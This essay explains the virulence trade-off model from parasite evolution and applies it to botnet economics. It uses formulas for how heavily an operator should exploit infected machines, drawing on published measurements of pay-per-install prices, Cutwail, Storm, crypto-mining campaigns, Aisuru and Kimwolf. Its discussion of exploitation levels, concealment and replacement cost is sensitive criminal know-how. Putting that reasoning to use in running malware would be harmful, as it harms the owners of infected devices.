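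It is less clear that HIV has been moving towards an optimum. Kun and colleagues cite studies that found virulence falling in Uganda, unchanged in Switzerland and rising in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands. The model allows all of these results, because a virus can approach its optimum from either side, so they do little to test it. Ebert and Bull raise a more basic problem, citing indirect evidence that most of the transmission that matters happens within months of infection, whereas deaths in untreated patients peak after about ten years. If so, the virus loses very little by killing the patient.

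In Marek's disease, which a herpesvirus causes in chickens, experimenters could directly change how much transmission the virus loses by killing its host. Infected birds shed the virus in dust from their feathers. Since 1970 farmers have used "leaky" vaccines, which prevent illness but still let birds catch the virus and pass it on. In the same period the virus became much deadlier to unvaccinated birds. In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chickens, in groups of 20, with five strains. Among unvaccinated birds, the mildest strain killed 60% within two months, while the two deadliest killed every bird within ten days, before it had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less virus on any given day, but nearly all survived. Over the whole experiment, vaccination increased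 shedding of the deadliest strains by several orders of magnitude, to more than that of the mildest.

In a second experiment, the researchers housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds infected with either of the two deadliest strains died without infecting any companions. Vaccinated birds infected with the same strains lived for 30 days or more, and all their companions caught the virus and died. A third strain took six days longer than the deadliest two to kill all the unvaccinated birds it infected, and that was enough time for it to spread from them to every companion.

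These experiments are the clearest evidence that a host's death can stop a lethal strain from spreading and that keeping the host alive removes that obstacle. They don't establish that vaccines made the virus deadlier. Read and colleagues note that poultry farming changed in other ways too. For instance, farmers began slaughtering meat chickens at half the previous age, which should also favour virulence because it ends infections early even when the virus is mild. Leaky vaccines can also help protect unvaccinated birds. According to the review *Livestock disease resilience*, unvaccinated birds were less likely to fall ill after contact with vaccinated carriers than with unvaccinated ones, apparently because they took in a smaller dose.

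### Rivals in the same host

In the basic model, each parasite has a host to itself. When two or more parasites share a host, which is called coinfection, whatever one leaves unused is available to the others. A parasite that spares the host then bears the full loss from its restraint but shares the benefit with the others.

The formula can capture part of this effect. Suppose a rival strain takes over the host at a rate h that doesn't depend on how much harm the first strain does. A takeover ends the first strain's infection just as clearance does, so the best virulence becomes s(m + g + h)/(1 − s). With the earlier figures and h = 0.1, it doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If faster-growing strains also outcompete slower ones inside the host, as many models assume, selection favours virulence even more strongly. But when the parasites in a host are close relatives, selection can favour lower virulence,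 because restraint by one helps copies of its genes in the others.

Cressler and colleagues cite experiments on malaria in mice in which the most virulent strain dominated mixed infections. Sabelis and Metz report a similar pattern in the parasitic worms of fig wasps, which do more harm in wasp species where more wasps share a fig. In some species, usually a single wasp pollinates each fig, so the worms she brings can leave only on her own offspring. In others, many wasps enter the same fig and their worms mix. But sharing a fig also lets worms move between wasp families, which should favour virulence even without competition between worms, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of competition.

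Coinfection can also reverse the predicted effect of clearance. Ebert and Mangin replaced 80% of the water fleas in some of their experimental populations. This cut infections short, which should have favoured more virulent parasites, but the parasites evolved to be less virulent. Theorists later explained that removing so many hosts had also reduced competition between strains within the remaining ones. Clearance unrelated to harm therefore favours virulence only if it does not reduce this competition too much.

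### Spreading without a healthy host

A cold spreads best if its host feels well enough to go out and meet people. Ewald argued that parasites that don't need their hosts to move around lose less by making them ill. A mosquito can bite a malaria patient who cannot get out of bed, and hospital staff or contaminated water can carry an infection between people who never meet. Some parasites can spread even after their host dies, and Kun and colleagues note that people can catch Ebola from a corpse.

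Mathematical models have since shown that spread by insects does not always favour virulence, because the outcome depends on how illness changes the chances of transmission over the course of an infection. Cressler and colleagues call the evidence on insect-borne disease equivocal.

Serial passage experiments in the laboratory are a purer example of transmission that requires nothing from the host. Researchers move a parasite from one animal to the next themselves, often with a syringe, and virulence usually rises quickly. Sabelis and Metz conclude that parasites are normally less virulent than they could be, because they depend on their hosts' survival. But Ebert and Bull point out that the passaged parasites often become worse at spreading naturally, whereas the trade-off model predicts that they should become better. The experiments therefore support the idea that the need to spread limits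 virulence, but not the idea that more virulent parasites are more infectious.

Parasites that pass only from parent to offspring are at the other extreme, since they can multiply only if their hosts reproduce. Theory predicts that they will have low virulence, and strong evidence supports this. In one experiment, a team that included Bull grew two groups of bacteria infected with a virus. In the first group, the virus could spread only when the bacteria divided, while in the second it could also jump between them. Infected bacteria in the first group came to multiply much faster than those in the second.

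A parasite can also lose less from its host's death if it has a long-lived stage outside the host. Spores that survive for years in soil or dust, for example, can infect new hosts long after the old one has died. Biologists call this idea the "Curse of the Pharaoh", after Lord Carnarvon's death following his visit to Tutankhamun's tomb. In the first mathematical models, it held only while the numbers of hosts and parasites were still changing. In later models, it also held under other conditions, such as when several strains can share a host or when the parasite leaves the host only after killing it.

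A comparison of 16 human respiratory parasites supports the idea that parasites that survive longer outside a host are more harmful. Deadly ones such as smallpox and tuberculosis last much longer outside the body than common cold viruses. But among 16 viruses that infect bacteria, the more virulent ones survived less well outside their hosts. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* found no common pattern in 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment.

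### Why growing epidemics favour virulence

R0 is the average number of infections a host causes, regardless of when it causes them. Once an epidemic has stabilized, this timing doesn't affect which strain wins. But while the epidemic is growing, an early infection adds more to a strain's spread than a late one because it can start causing infections of its own sooner.

At the start of an epidemic, when nearly all hosts are uninfected, the number of infections grows at a daily rate of

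r = b(v) − (m + g + v).

With the figures in the table's first column, a strain with v = 0.1 causes 0.4 new infections a day and loses 0.2, so it grows at 0.2 a day. A strain with v = 0.4 causes 0.8 and loses 0.5, so it grows at 0.3, the highest rate on this curve. The virulent strain causes fewer infections per host in total, 1.6 against 2, but it causes them sooner. Starting from equal numbers, it would be about seven times as common as the milder strain after 20 days. Once the milder strain has reached equilibrium and halved the number of uninfected hosts, each case of the virulent strain leads to only 0.8 new ones, and the virulent strain dies out.

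Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment with two strains of a virus that infects bacteria. One strain spread mostly by killing its host, and the other mostly let the host live and copied itself whenever the host divided. The virulent strain dominated early in the epidemic, and the milder one overtook it as infections became common. The researchers had used a model to predict both the pattern and the quantities in advance. The effect is much harder to isolate outside the laboratory, because hosts evolve and doctors intervene during the epidemic.

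How hosts are connected also affects virulence. A virulent strain quickly infects the hosts near it, and then does well only if it can reach uninfected hosts farther away. In experiments with bacterial viruses, virulence was lower where researchers limited movement between groups of hosts, although Kun and colleagues note that in some models limited movement has the opposite effect.

### Ebert and Bull's objection

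In the 1990s some biologists hoped to make diseases less harmful by changing the conditions in which they evolve. They reasoned that if better hygiene reduced transmission, parasites would become milder as a side effect. Ebert and Bull criticised this approach in 2003. They accepted that the trade-off model might apply to some parasites but thought the mechanism too weak to produce large, rapid changes.

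Part of their argument is that hygiene acts on transmission, so it changes virulence only to the extent that the two are correlated across strains. If many strains are more infectious without being more harmful, or more harmful without being more infectious, even strong selection on transmission will barely change virulence. The model can then correctly predict the direction of change and still be of no practical use.

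They also question its two main assumptions, that a host's death hurts the parasite and that transmission and harm always go together. Poliovirus multiplies in the gut, where it does no obvious damage, and more than 99% of infections cause no symptoms. Paralysis occurs when the virus enters the nervous system, so the worst harm has little to do with how well the virus spreads. Kun and colleagues later made a similar point about COVID-19, in which death does not shorten the infectious period. In such cases the amount of harm has little effect on the parasite's success, so selection does little to limit it.

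Ebert and Bull give diphtheria as an example of what works better. The harmful form of the bacterium makes a toxin that inflames the throat, which presumably helps it grow and spread. The vaccine makes people immune to the toxin itself. After mass vaccination the harmful form became rarer, and it came back where vaccination lapsed. The basic model predicts instead that a vaccine that protects hosts from harm will favour more virulence, as leaky vaccines may have done in chickens. Ebert and Bull argue that the vaccine made the toxin useless to the bacterium, so selection acted against virulence directly. They acknowledge that the model can account for this, but only if someone extends it to include what the toxin does.

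Cressler and colleagues reply that direct evidence for the trade-off may be scarce because the experiments are difficult. Few measure the host death rates, transmission rates and recovery rates that appear in the equations. They propose judging the model by its predictions about how virulence changes with circumstances. The predictions about parent-to-offspring transmission and limited movement have done well, while experiments on host mortality have had mixed results. Ebert and Bull do not dispute the results on parent-to-offspring transmission, but they attribute them to direct selection against virulence, since a parasite transmitted this way fails whenever its host fails to reproduce.

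For *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019) went through 6,122 studies and found only 29 that they could use. They reanalysed the raw data on a common scale. In the eight studies that met their strictest criteria, parasites that multiplied faster inside the host did more harm, with a slope of 0.62 and a standard error of 0.24. This result loses statistical significance if one study is left out. Faster multiplication also went with more transmission, with a slope of 0.95 and a standard error of 0.30, although only four studies of this relationship met the strict criteria.

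The meta-analysis had nine studies of the direct link between virulence and transmission, which is the core of the model, and only because it relaxed its inclusion criteria. The slope was −0.02 with a standard error of 0.29, which is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. The meta-analysis also could not confirm that transmission levels off as harm increases, and without that there is no intermediate optimum level of harm. For the link between recovery and virulence, it had only one usable study, Anderson and May's own work on myxoma.

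*Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens* (Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues, 2017) found that, across 61 human parasites, the slower-growing ones were more virulent. This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because the model compares strains that face the same trade-off, and tuberculosis and the common cold differ in far more than growth rate. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* (Wargo, Kurath and colleagues, 2021) reports a more serious exception. It compared strains of one trout virus in a single host species, and the classical trade-off still did not fit.

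Ebert and Bull's objection therefore still applies to predictions of how virulent a particular parasite will become. It is weaker against the reasoning about clearance, which is only that selection limits a harm to the extent that the harm shortens the infection or otherwise reduces spread. That extent has to be checked separately for each kind of harm, because a parasite can be under strong pressure not to kill its host within a week and under almost none to prevent a death ten years later.

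## The operator's calculation: how hard to use an infected machine

A botnet operator faces much the same trade-off as a parasite. Using a machine harder earns more each day, but the owner may notice sooner and remove the malware. The best level of use depends partly on how long the machine would stay infected if the malware did nothing and on the price of a replacement.

### Income over the life of one machine

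Let x be the exploitation level, the share of a machine's resources that the malware uses, from 0 to 1. A fully used machine earns R a day, so a machine at level x earns Rx. The operator loses machines at a daily rate of k + ax². The first term, k, covers losses that have nothing to do with the malware's conduct, as when the owner buys a new computer. The second, ax², is the detection hazard, the chance per day that the malware's own conduct leads someone to notice and remove it. A machine lasts 1/(k + ax²) days on average, so its expected lifetime income is

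L(x) = Rx / (k + ax²).

The derivative is zero where ax² = k, so income peaks at

x* = √(k/a),

or at full use if that number is above 1. When the peak falls below full use, the malware's conduct causes exactly half of all losses there. (This is the biological trade-off model with s = 1/2 and income in place of transmission.)

Suppose a = 0.04 per day and k is either 0.01 or 0.04. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative, not measurements.

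| Exploitation level | Average life, k = 0.01 | Lifetime income, k = 0.01 | Lifetime income, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96 days | 9.6R | 2.5R |
| 0.5 | 50 days | 25R | 10R |
| 1 | 20 days | 20R | 12.5R |

With k at 0.01, half use is best. The machine earns half as much per day as at full use but lasts two and a half times as long. One-tenth use is much worse than either, because the machine lasts only about twice as long as at half use and earns a fifth as much per day. An operator can therefore lose more by using a machine too lightly than by using it too heavily.

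If k, the rate at which machines are lost regardless of how hard they are used, is 0.04, the operator does best by using each machine fully. In the same way, clearance unrelated to harm favours a more virulent parasite. Rivals and reckless neighbours can raise k, and if they raise it this far, restraint is not a dominant strategy.

The result also depends on the square in ax². If the hazard rose only in proportion to use, lifetime income would be Rx/(k + ax), which keeps rising up to x = 1, so full use would always be best. Restraint earns the operator more only if heavy use is disproportionately risky. That is plausible for a computer, whose owner may notice nothing until a video starts to stutter. But the operator should then use the machine up to the point where the owner would notice, which may allow quite heavy use.

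Better hiding lowers a, which raises the best level of use. If a program concealed its activity well enough to cut a from 0.04 to 0.01, the best level would rise from half to full use. An operator who gets better at hiding can therefore show less restraint, and may do more harm to each host.

### Impatience

A dollar next month may be worth less to an operator than a dollar today. If the value of future income falls at a rate d per day, a dollar on day t is worth e^(−dt) now. The chance that the machine is still infected on day t is e^(−(k + ax²)t). Multiplying the two by Rx and adding up over all future days gives

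Rx / (k + d + ax²).

Impatience therefore has the same effect as a larger k. When k is 0.01, a d of 0.03 is enough to make full use the best choice.

Ordinary interest barely changes how hard the operator should use each machine. A rate of 10% a year is about 0.0003 per day, which raises the best level of use only from 0.5 to about 0.51. The risk of losing the whole botnet matters much more. If there is a 3% chance each day that the police or a rival will shut it down, the operator can expect it to last about a month and should use every machine fully from the start.

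### Buying replacements

The lifetime formula suits an operator who cannot easily get another machine. Many operators instead keep a botnet of roughly fixed size and replace what they lose. If c is the replacement cost, the daily profit per machine is

Rx − c(k + ax²).

Profit is highest where the extra income from slightly harder use equals the extra spending on replacements. That gives

x* = R / (2ac),

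again capped at 1. Here k has dropped out, because the operator pays for those losses at any level of use.

Let R be 2 cents, with k = 0.01 and a = 0.04 as before. If a new bot costs 25 cents, full use is best and makes a profit of 0.75 cents a day, compared with 0.5 cents for half use. At lower prices, the advantage of full use is larger. If a new bot costs 50 cents, half use is best, but the profit is zero because 50 cents is the most a machine can earn in its lifetime. Above that price, the operator should give up. In this example, restraint is both best and profitable only when bots cost between 25 and 50 cents.

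The same pattern holds with other numbers. As long as the business makes a profit, an operator with replaceable machines should use them at least as hard as the level given by the lifetime formula, and usually harder. The two formulas give the same result only when a machine costs what it can earn. Competition between operators could push prices up to that point, so restraint is most likely where vulnerable machines are scarce. The 2004 Windows firewall update would have encouraged restraint by raising c.

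Rearranging the formula gives a condition that real prices can help to test. Restraint pays only if

a > R / (2c),

where a is the extra daily loss that full use would cause.

### What a replacement cost in 2010

Around 2010 an operator could pay a "pay-per-install" service to put malware on other people's computers. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the services' own downloaders and collected over a million copies of customers' malware. The operators of 12 of the world's 20 most common malware families at the time bought infections this way.

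A thousand installs cost $100 to $180 in the most popular regions, often the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the least popular, mainly in Asia. That is 0.7 to 18 cents a machine, which is below the 25 cents at which restraint becomes profitable in the worked example. Caballero and colleagues thought installs were cheap enough that an operator could rebuild a whole botnet after the authorities had taken it down.

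Real income figures are harder to find, and the best come from Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. In 2010, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues persuaded hosting companies to shut down more than 20 of its servers and obtained the contents of 16, as they report in *The Underground Economy of Spam*. They also had a copy of a private forum where spammers traded. A thousand malware installs sold there for $13 if the machines were in Asia, $35 in Europe and $125 in the United States.

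Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate that Cutwail's operators made $1.7 million to $4.2 million in profit from June 2009 onwards. That is about three to eight cents per machine per day, assuming about 450 days of operation and an average of 121,336 addresses online per day. The figure is rough because the profit estimate relies on advertised prices and the researchers counted machines only in August 2010. But even at three cents a day, an Asian machine paid for itself in half a day and an American one in four days.

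These numbers suggest that restraint would have been unprofitable for Cutwail's operators. By the condition above, sparing an American machine would have paid only if full use caused them to lose at least 12% of machines a day, three times the rate in the worked example. For an Asian machine, full use would have had to end the average infection in less than a day. India alone had 38% of Cutwail's bots, and the researchers suggest that the operators may have chosen it because machines there were cheap.

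Losses may have been that high at times. Forum members reported that botnets sometimes shrank by half in a day, though some of that was probably people switching their computers off. If heavy use had caused all of the loss, restraint would have paid on American machines but still not on Asian ones. Replacing half of Cutwail's machines every day would have cost about $790 a day at the Asian price and about $7,600 at the American price, against an estimated daily profit of $3,800 to $9,300. The American price could have wiped out the profit.

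The records show Cutwail sending spam with almost no pauses. The daily workload per bot ranged from about 2,600 emails for one customer to 342,000 for another. According to Stone-Gross and colleagues, a customer who split an address list into small pieces across many bots left most of them idle. Light use of a machine may therefore reflect poor management rather than caution about the host.

Cutwail's operators tried to hide their malware. The program that installed the spam software usually added a rootkit, which conceals malware from the owner and from security software. Customers of pay-per-install services changed the outward form of their programs every 11 days on average, and more than twice a day for one malware family, so that antivirus software would not recognise them. These measures protect an operator's control of a machine without reducing its daily income, which makes them more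 attractive than using the machine less.

### Blacklists and the value of speed

Email providers use blacklists to reject messages from addresses that have recently sent spam. About 75% of Cutwail's bots were on at least one blacklist within six hours of coming online, and 90% within about 18 hours. A blacklisted machine is still infected, but fewer of its emails get through, and the forum's members paid more for machines with a clean record.

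This is a good reason to send slowly only if a slow sender stays off the blacklists for much longer. If nearly every bot ends up on a list within a day regardless of how much it sends, the operator should send as much as possible in the first few hours. Cutwail's records do not show which is true, because they include no comparison of otherwise similar bots sending at different speeds. The operators' behaviour suggests that they saw little benefit in slowing down. Goodman and Rounthwaite also concluded, from an earlier economic model, that spammers should send as fast as they can.

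Spam needs volume because so few people respond to it. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the response rate from inside the Storm botnet. They ran eight of the relay machines that passed orders to Storm's bots, and changed the links in some of the spam to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Over 26 days, almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they had handled about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day.

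Hiring someone to send those emails would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times the sales revenue. Kanich and colleagues infer that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, because a paying customer would have lost money. The researchers warn strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a very small sample.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of what a new bot cost Storm. The botnet spread through emails that invited people to download a fake postcard program. One person ran the program for about every 265,000 emails sent in one campaign and every 178,000 in another. The same number of emails advertising the pharmacy would have brought in about $2.10 and $1.40 in sales, respectively. That is roughly ten times what an American machine cost on the install market two years later.

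This probably overstates the cost, because about half the sales revenue would have gone to the pharmacy and Storm was not always short of sending capacity. The pharmacy campaign was inactive on 7 of the 26 days. Still, an operator who had to recruit bots by email had more to lose from careless use than one who could buy them for pennies. That may help explain Schneier's 2007 observation that Storm did not slow its hosts down.

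### Later prices

The 2010 prices are out of date, and later figures are less complete. According to *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, by 2016 developers were paying between 10 cents and $1.50 per install to distribute programs such as those that insert advertisements into web pages. The market for these programs was partly separate from the market for outright malware. At $1.50 per install, with the illustrative loss rates used above, an operator could break even only if a fully used machine would earn at least six cents a day. At that minimum, the operator would break even only by running the machine at half use.

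Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis (2018), in *Business Model of a Botnet*, estimated costs and revenue for several criminal businesses. A service that knocked websites offline earned $26,000 a month. They matched this revenue with a botnet of 30,000 machines, which gives 87 cents per machine per month, or about three cents a day. They put the cost of a new infection at about nine cents, but this is only the midpoint of prices published around 2011. On these figures, an infection earned back its cost in just over three days.

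Their estimate for spam is much higher, at $30 per machine per month, but it is probably wrong. They divide the projected revenue of the entire Storm pharmacy campaign by 10,000 bots, but Kanich and colleagues saw more than 75,000 through their small share of the network alone.

Replacement can also take almost no effort. Mirai, a botnet of cameras and other household devices, kept its malware only in memory, so restarting a device removed it. But an operator who kept a list of past victims' addresses could usually infect the device again almost at once. An operator who loses devices often but can replace them so easily has little reason to use them gently. Putman and colleagues concede that their account of how cheaply such a botnet could maintain itself is speculative.

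Residential proxy services sell traffic instead of machines. In August 2026, Bright Data's *Residential Proxies Pricing* advertised a starting price of $5.88 per gigabyte. This is a commercial list price, and whoever supplies the connections receives only part of it. At that price, two cents buys 3.4 megabytes of traffic through a home connection, less data than many people use in a minute of video.

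Operators in this business might use each machine lightly even if no owner ever noticed anything, because light traffic makes each address look like an ordinary household to websites. *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026) reports that BADBOX 2.0, a botnet of 10 million televisions, faked 5 billion ad requests a week. That is only about three an hour per television. In May 2026, someone copied large amounts of data from websites and spread the work evenly over more than 1.4 million addresses, in a case that Krebs connects with the Popa botnet.

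### Whether owners notice heavy use

The argument for restraint assumes that heavier use leads to faster removal, and there is some support for this. *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero) notes that users complain about intrusive programs such as adware, and that security companies then flag these programs as undesirable. Caballero and colleagues reason that each additional piece of malware on a machine makes its owner more likely to discover the infection. Neither point establishes how quickly the risk grows, which determines whether restraint is profitable.

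Owners are bad at noticing light use of their machines. In a US survey for *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026), only 8.8% of respondents correctly identified how residential proxies work, although 17.2% said they were using an app that paid them for spare bandwidth. After being told what such apps do, 76.5% said they would be concerned about strangers' traffic passing through their connection. An advocacy group's report, described in *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026), suggests that criminals may have used the connections of millions of Americans without their knowledge.

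The survey measured understanding rather than detection, and its authors work for a security software company. But if owners rarely notice traffic passing through their connection, they might not notice ten times as much. An operator could then raise x a lot without raising the hazard much. The hazard is probably higher for processor time than for bandwidth.

### Whether operators know the risk

To choose the best x, an operator needs to know roughly how much heavy use shortens an infection. Cutwail's operators had unusually good data. Each bot reported how many emails it had delivered, what errors it had met and whether it was on a blacklist. But when a machine stops reporting, the operator cannot easily tell whether its owner found the malware, bought a new computer or went on holiday. To estimate a, the operator would have to use similar machines at different intensities and compare how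 long the infections last.

An operator who guesses how hard to use a machine may hold back for no benefit. *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem* (2021) tested malware for household devices against a detection system. Some variants sent out stolen data at wider intervals, which people commonly assume makes detection less likely. The system still caught them very often, and in every malware family the cautious attackers ended up with a lower payoff. In terms of the formula, k accounted for most of the risk, and reducing x lowered income without delaying detection much. However, the experiment used a purpose-built detector, and most homes have nothing like it, so the result is stronger evidence that caution can fail than that it usually does.

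### Whether operators expect to last, and who decides

Some operators have good reason to plan for the long term. When Google and two security companies disrupted BADBOX 2.0 in July 2025, most of the internet domains that controlled Popa also went down, but according to Krebs, several dozen replacements appeared immediately. (NetNut's parent company denies that Popa is a botnet.) Google and the FBI acted against the network again in 2026, but *NetNut/Popa was a capacity disruption, not just a botnet takedown* (Wes, 2026) argues that the network's capacity could return through resellers and other brands.

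Cutwail also survived repeated attacks. The closure of hosting companies disrupted it in 2008 and 2009, and a security company's attempt in 2010 reduced its spam for only several weeks. Its operator could reasonably expect to be in business the next month, which makes cheap replacements a better explanation than impatience alone for why Cutwail used its machines so heavily.

Even a patient owner may not control how heavily the infected machines are used. Cutwail's operators rented capacity to other spammers, who could set their own sending rates through a web page. A forum advertised monthly rentals at $10,000 for 100 million emails a day. A customer whose rental ends in a week has no reason to care whether the machines survive longer. The owner could raise the price to cover the damage or limit the sending rate to reduce it, but would first have to know how much damage heavy use did.

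A similar conflict arises when an operator sells installs on machines that already belong to a botnet. The operator is paid immediately for each new program, but each one raises the risk of discovery for the programs already there. Caballero and colleagues saw services put several customers' malware on the same machine, with no attempt to guarantee exclusive use. A buyer could not have checked such a guarantee. On a shared machine, the other customers' conduct adds to each buyer's k, as a rival strain does for a parasite.

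## How long-lived botnets spare and guard their hosts

A botnet operator can make money from an infected machine in several ways, and some burden the owner far more than others. The table compares five common ones.

| Business | What the operator sells | What the owner may notice | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Bulk email delivery | Rejected email, because the address is on blacklists | Cutwail's business survived several shutdowns |
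| Click fraud | Fake views of advertisements | Very little | Potentially as long as the device, if the malware came with it |
| Mining | Newly created cryptocurrency | A slow machine and a higher electricity bill | The richest campaigns ran for about four years |
| Floods for hire | Attacks on a target of the customer's choice | A slow connection during attacks | Aisuru operated for about 19 months |
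| Residential proxies | The use of a home internet address | Blocked websites or a slow connection | Popa ran for four years |

The last column mostly describes whole botnets, because researchers have rarely measured how long a single machine stays infected. A botnet can last for years while its operator loses and replaces every machine in it, so its age is weak evidence that the operator treated those machines gently.

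Operators also run several businesses on one botnet. *Windows Botnet x47.c Offers AI API Draining, 18 Attack Methods* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a botnet whose sellers advertised proxying and password theft as well as attacks. "AI API draining" apparently means running up someone's bill for AI services. A machine in such a botnet might be nearly idle one day and run at full capacity the next.

### Mining as a test of restraint

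Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Monero award new coins to computers that solve mathematical puzzles. Miners usually join a pool, which divides the coins according to how much work each member does. A criminal miner's income therefore rises in proportion to the processor time the malware takes. Heavy mining also slows the machine, so the operator must weigh income against the risk of detection, much as the lifetime-income formula assumes.

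In the largest study of this business, *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) collected 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, about 1.2 million of them connected to mining. They extracted the account addresses where the malware sent its earnings, looked up what the pools had paid those accounts, and grouped related samples into campaigns.

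They found 2,235 campaigns that had mined about 741,000 Monero coins, or 4.4% of those in circulation. The coins were worth about $58 million at the time of payment, though nobody knows when the criminals sold them. Ten campaigns mined 60% of the total. The most successful, which the researchers named Freebuf, mined coins worth about $20 million in under three years and was still running in April 2019.

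Some miners ran only when the computer was idle, so the owner paid for electricity and worn hardware but did not have to put up with a slow machine. Others reduced their processor use only while a monitoring tool was open, which helped them avoid detection but spared the owner almost nothing.

Users of criminal forums recommended keeping a mining botnet below 2,000 machines to balance income and longevity. They were worried about mining pools, which may ban accounts that seem to have a botnet behind them. After Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported Freebuf's accounts, a pool banned two of them. Machines at 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses had been mining for these accounts, earning about $4 and $9 per address at the study's average exchange rate of $54 a coin. These figures are rough because a machine can go through several addresses, but they are well above the 10 cents to $1.50 that makers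 of unwanted software paid per install in 2016. An operator whose machines earn several times their replacement cost has little reason to use them gently.

The way the campaigns ended also suggests that operators had little reason for restraint. Monero changed its mining puzzle three times between April 2018 and March 2019, and each time operators had to update the mining software on their machines. After the first change, 28% of campaigns were still active, falling to 11% after the second and 3.5% after the third. The price of Monero also fell steeply in 2018, and some operators may have been slow to update rather than finished. But neither the price nor the puzzle depended on how heavily the malware used its hosts. An operator who expects to lose the business for such reasons does best by using every machine heavily in the meantime.

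Eight of the 15 campaigns that mined more than 10,000 coins ran for about four years, while 63% of all campaigns lasted less than one. A campaign that runs longer has more time to earn, whatever the reason for its survival, so these figures don't show that patience made the top campaigns rich. Earnings also depended heavily on when the pools paid out the coins. One of the top ten campaigns mined 21,389 coins worth $42,000 at payout, and another mined 22,520 worth $5 million. The study does not report which campaigns mined gently, so it cannot show whether gentle mining helped.

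### Aisuru's turn from floods to proxies

Selling DDoS attacks, which flood a target with traffic, is the loudest of the five businesses. Researchers first noticed Aisuru, a botnet of home routers, security cameras and similar devices, in August 2024. The following June it hit Brian Krebs's news site with 6.3 terabits (trillion bits) of traffic per second, the largest attack Google had handled at the time. Within months its attacks were approaching 30 terabits per second. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) estimated that the botnet had at least 700,000 devices, while Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated one to four million in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*.

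These floods also hurt people who shared an internet provider with the infected devices. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout wrote that several providers had seen attacks of more than 1.5 terabits per second coming from their own customers' homes. The traffic disrupted service for other customers and caused some of the providers' equipment to fail. Providers could not miss such an attack even if it lasted only a few minutes and the device's owner never noticed it. Some of the world's largest providers then began to share lists of Aisuru's control servers so that they could block them.

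By October 2025 Aisuru's operators had changed their malware to rent infected devices to residential proxy services. KrebsOnSecurity called this business "more low-key, lucrative and sustainable". An operator could earn a commission each time a device installed a proxy company's software. Demand for proxies was strong, partly from firms that collect web pages to train AI models.

The floods continued, and the largest came later, but this otherwise looks like a repeat of 2003 to 2006, when loud operators discovered that a quiet business paid better.

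### Kimwolf

In October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), someone used Aisuru to start a related botnet called Kimwolf, which spread mainly to cheap Android television boxes. Synthient, a company that tracks proxy networks, estimated that Kimwolf had just over 2 million devices by January. SecurityWeek reports that Synthient saw about 12 million IP addresses linked to it each week, so counting addresses would have overstated its size about six times.

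Kimwolf's operators sold proxy traffic, app installations and denial-of-service attacks. Maskify, a proxy seller that Synthient linked to the botnet, charged 30 cents a gigabyte, about a twentieth of Bright Data's list price. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes screenshots in which people behind Kimwolf offered bandwidth to other sellers for cash upfront. Synthient thought the cash helped pay for servers and development. But the operators would also have had reason to want early payment if they expected to lose the botnet soon.

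Kimwolf's operators had little reason to go easy on the devices they infected. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that after one attempt to shut down its control servers, the botnet grew from almost nothing to 2 million devices in a couple of days. When devices are this easy to replace, using them fully is the most profitable choice.

Most owners cannot easily tell whether a device in their home is infected, but some notice that their connection is bad and keep the device anyway. In January 2026 Benjamin Hatton, who works for a small internet provider, described such customers on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. When the provider told them their streaming box was moving terabytes of data a day and taking up their whole connection, they answered that they had bought it from Walmart or Amazon, or suspected a ploy to sell them cable television. They refused to unplug it because it gave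 them free TV.

Moving one terabyte a day takes about 93 megabits per second around the clock, which is not restrained use. The case also shows a gap in the argument that heavy use leads to removal, because owners must first notice the harm, trace it to the right device and want that device gone. If they find the box useful, an operator can use it very hard without losing it. Hatton's account is one person's summary of customer calls, so it does not show how common this is.

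Kimwolf was also easy for people who monitor the internet to notice. Its devices looked up their control server so often that the server's domain name spent weeks ahead of Google's at the top of a popularity chart kept by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) cites a count by the Chinese security firm XLab of 1.7 billion attack commands sent in three days of November. US prosecutors later alleged just over 25,000 commands in total, so they and XLab must have been counting different things.

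Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* describes a flood of 31.4 terabits per second at the end of the year, a new record. A few weeks later, Aisuru and Kimwolf attacked Cloudflare and its customers in a campaign known as "The Night Before Christmas".

The operators drew still more attention to themselves when researchers exposed them, which one would not expect from people who wanted only a steady income. Hours after Krebs's first article about Kimwolf in January 2026, attackers flooded Synthient's website, and the operators used the botnet's messages to publish personal information about Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage. In February, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Kimwolf had disrupted the anonymous communication network I2P for a week, starting around the time its operators began using I2P to protect their control servers.

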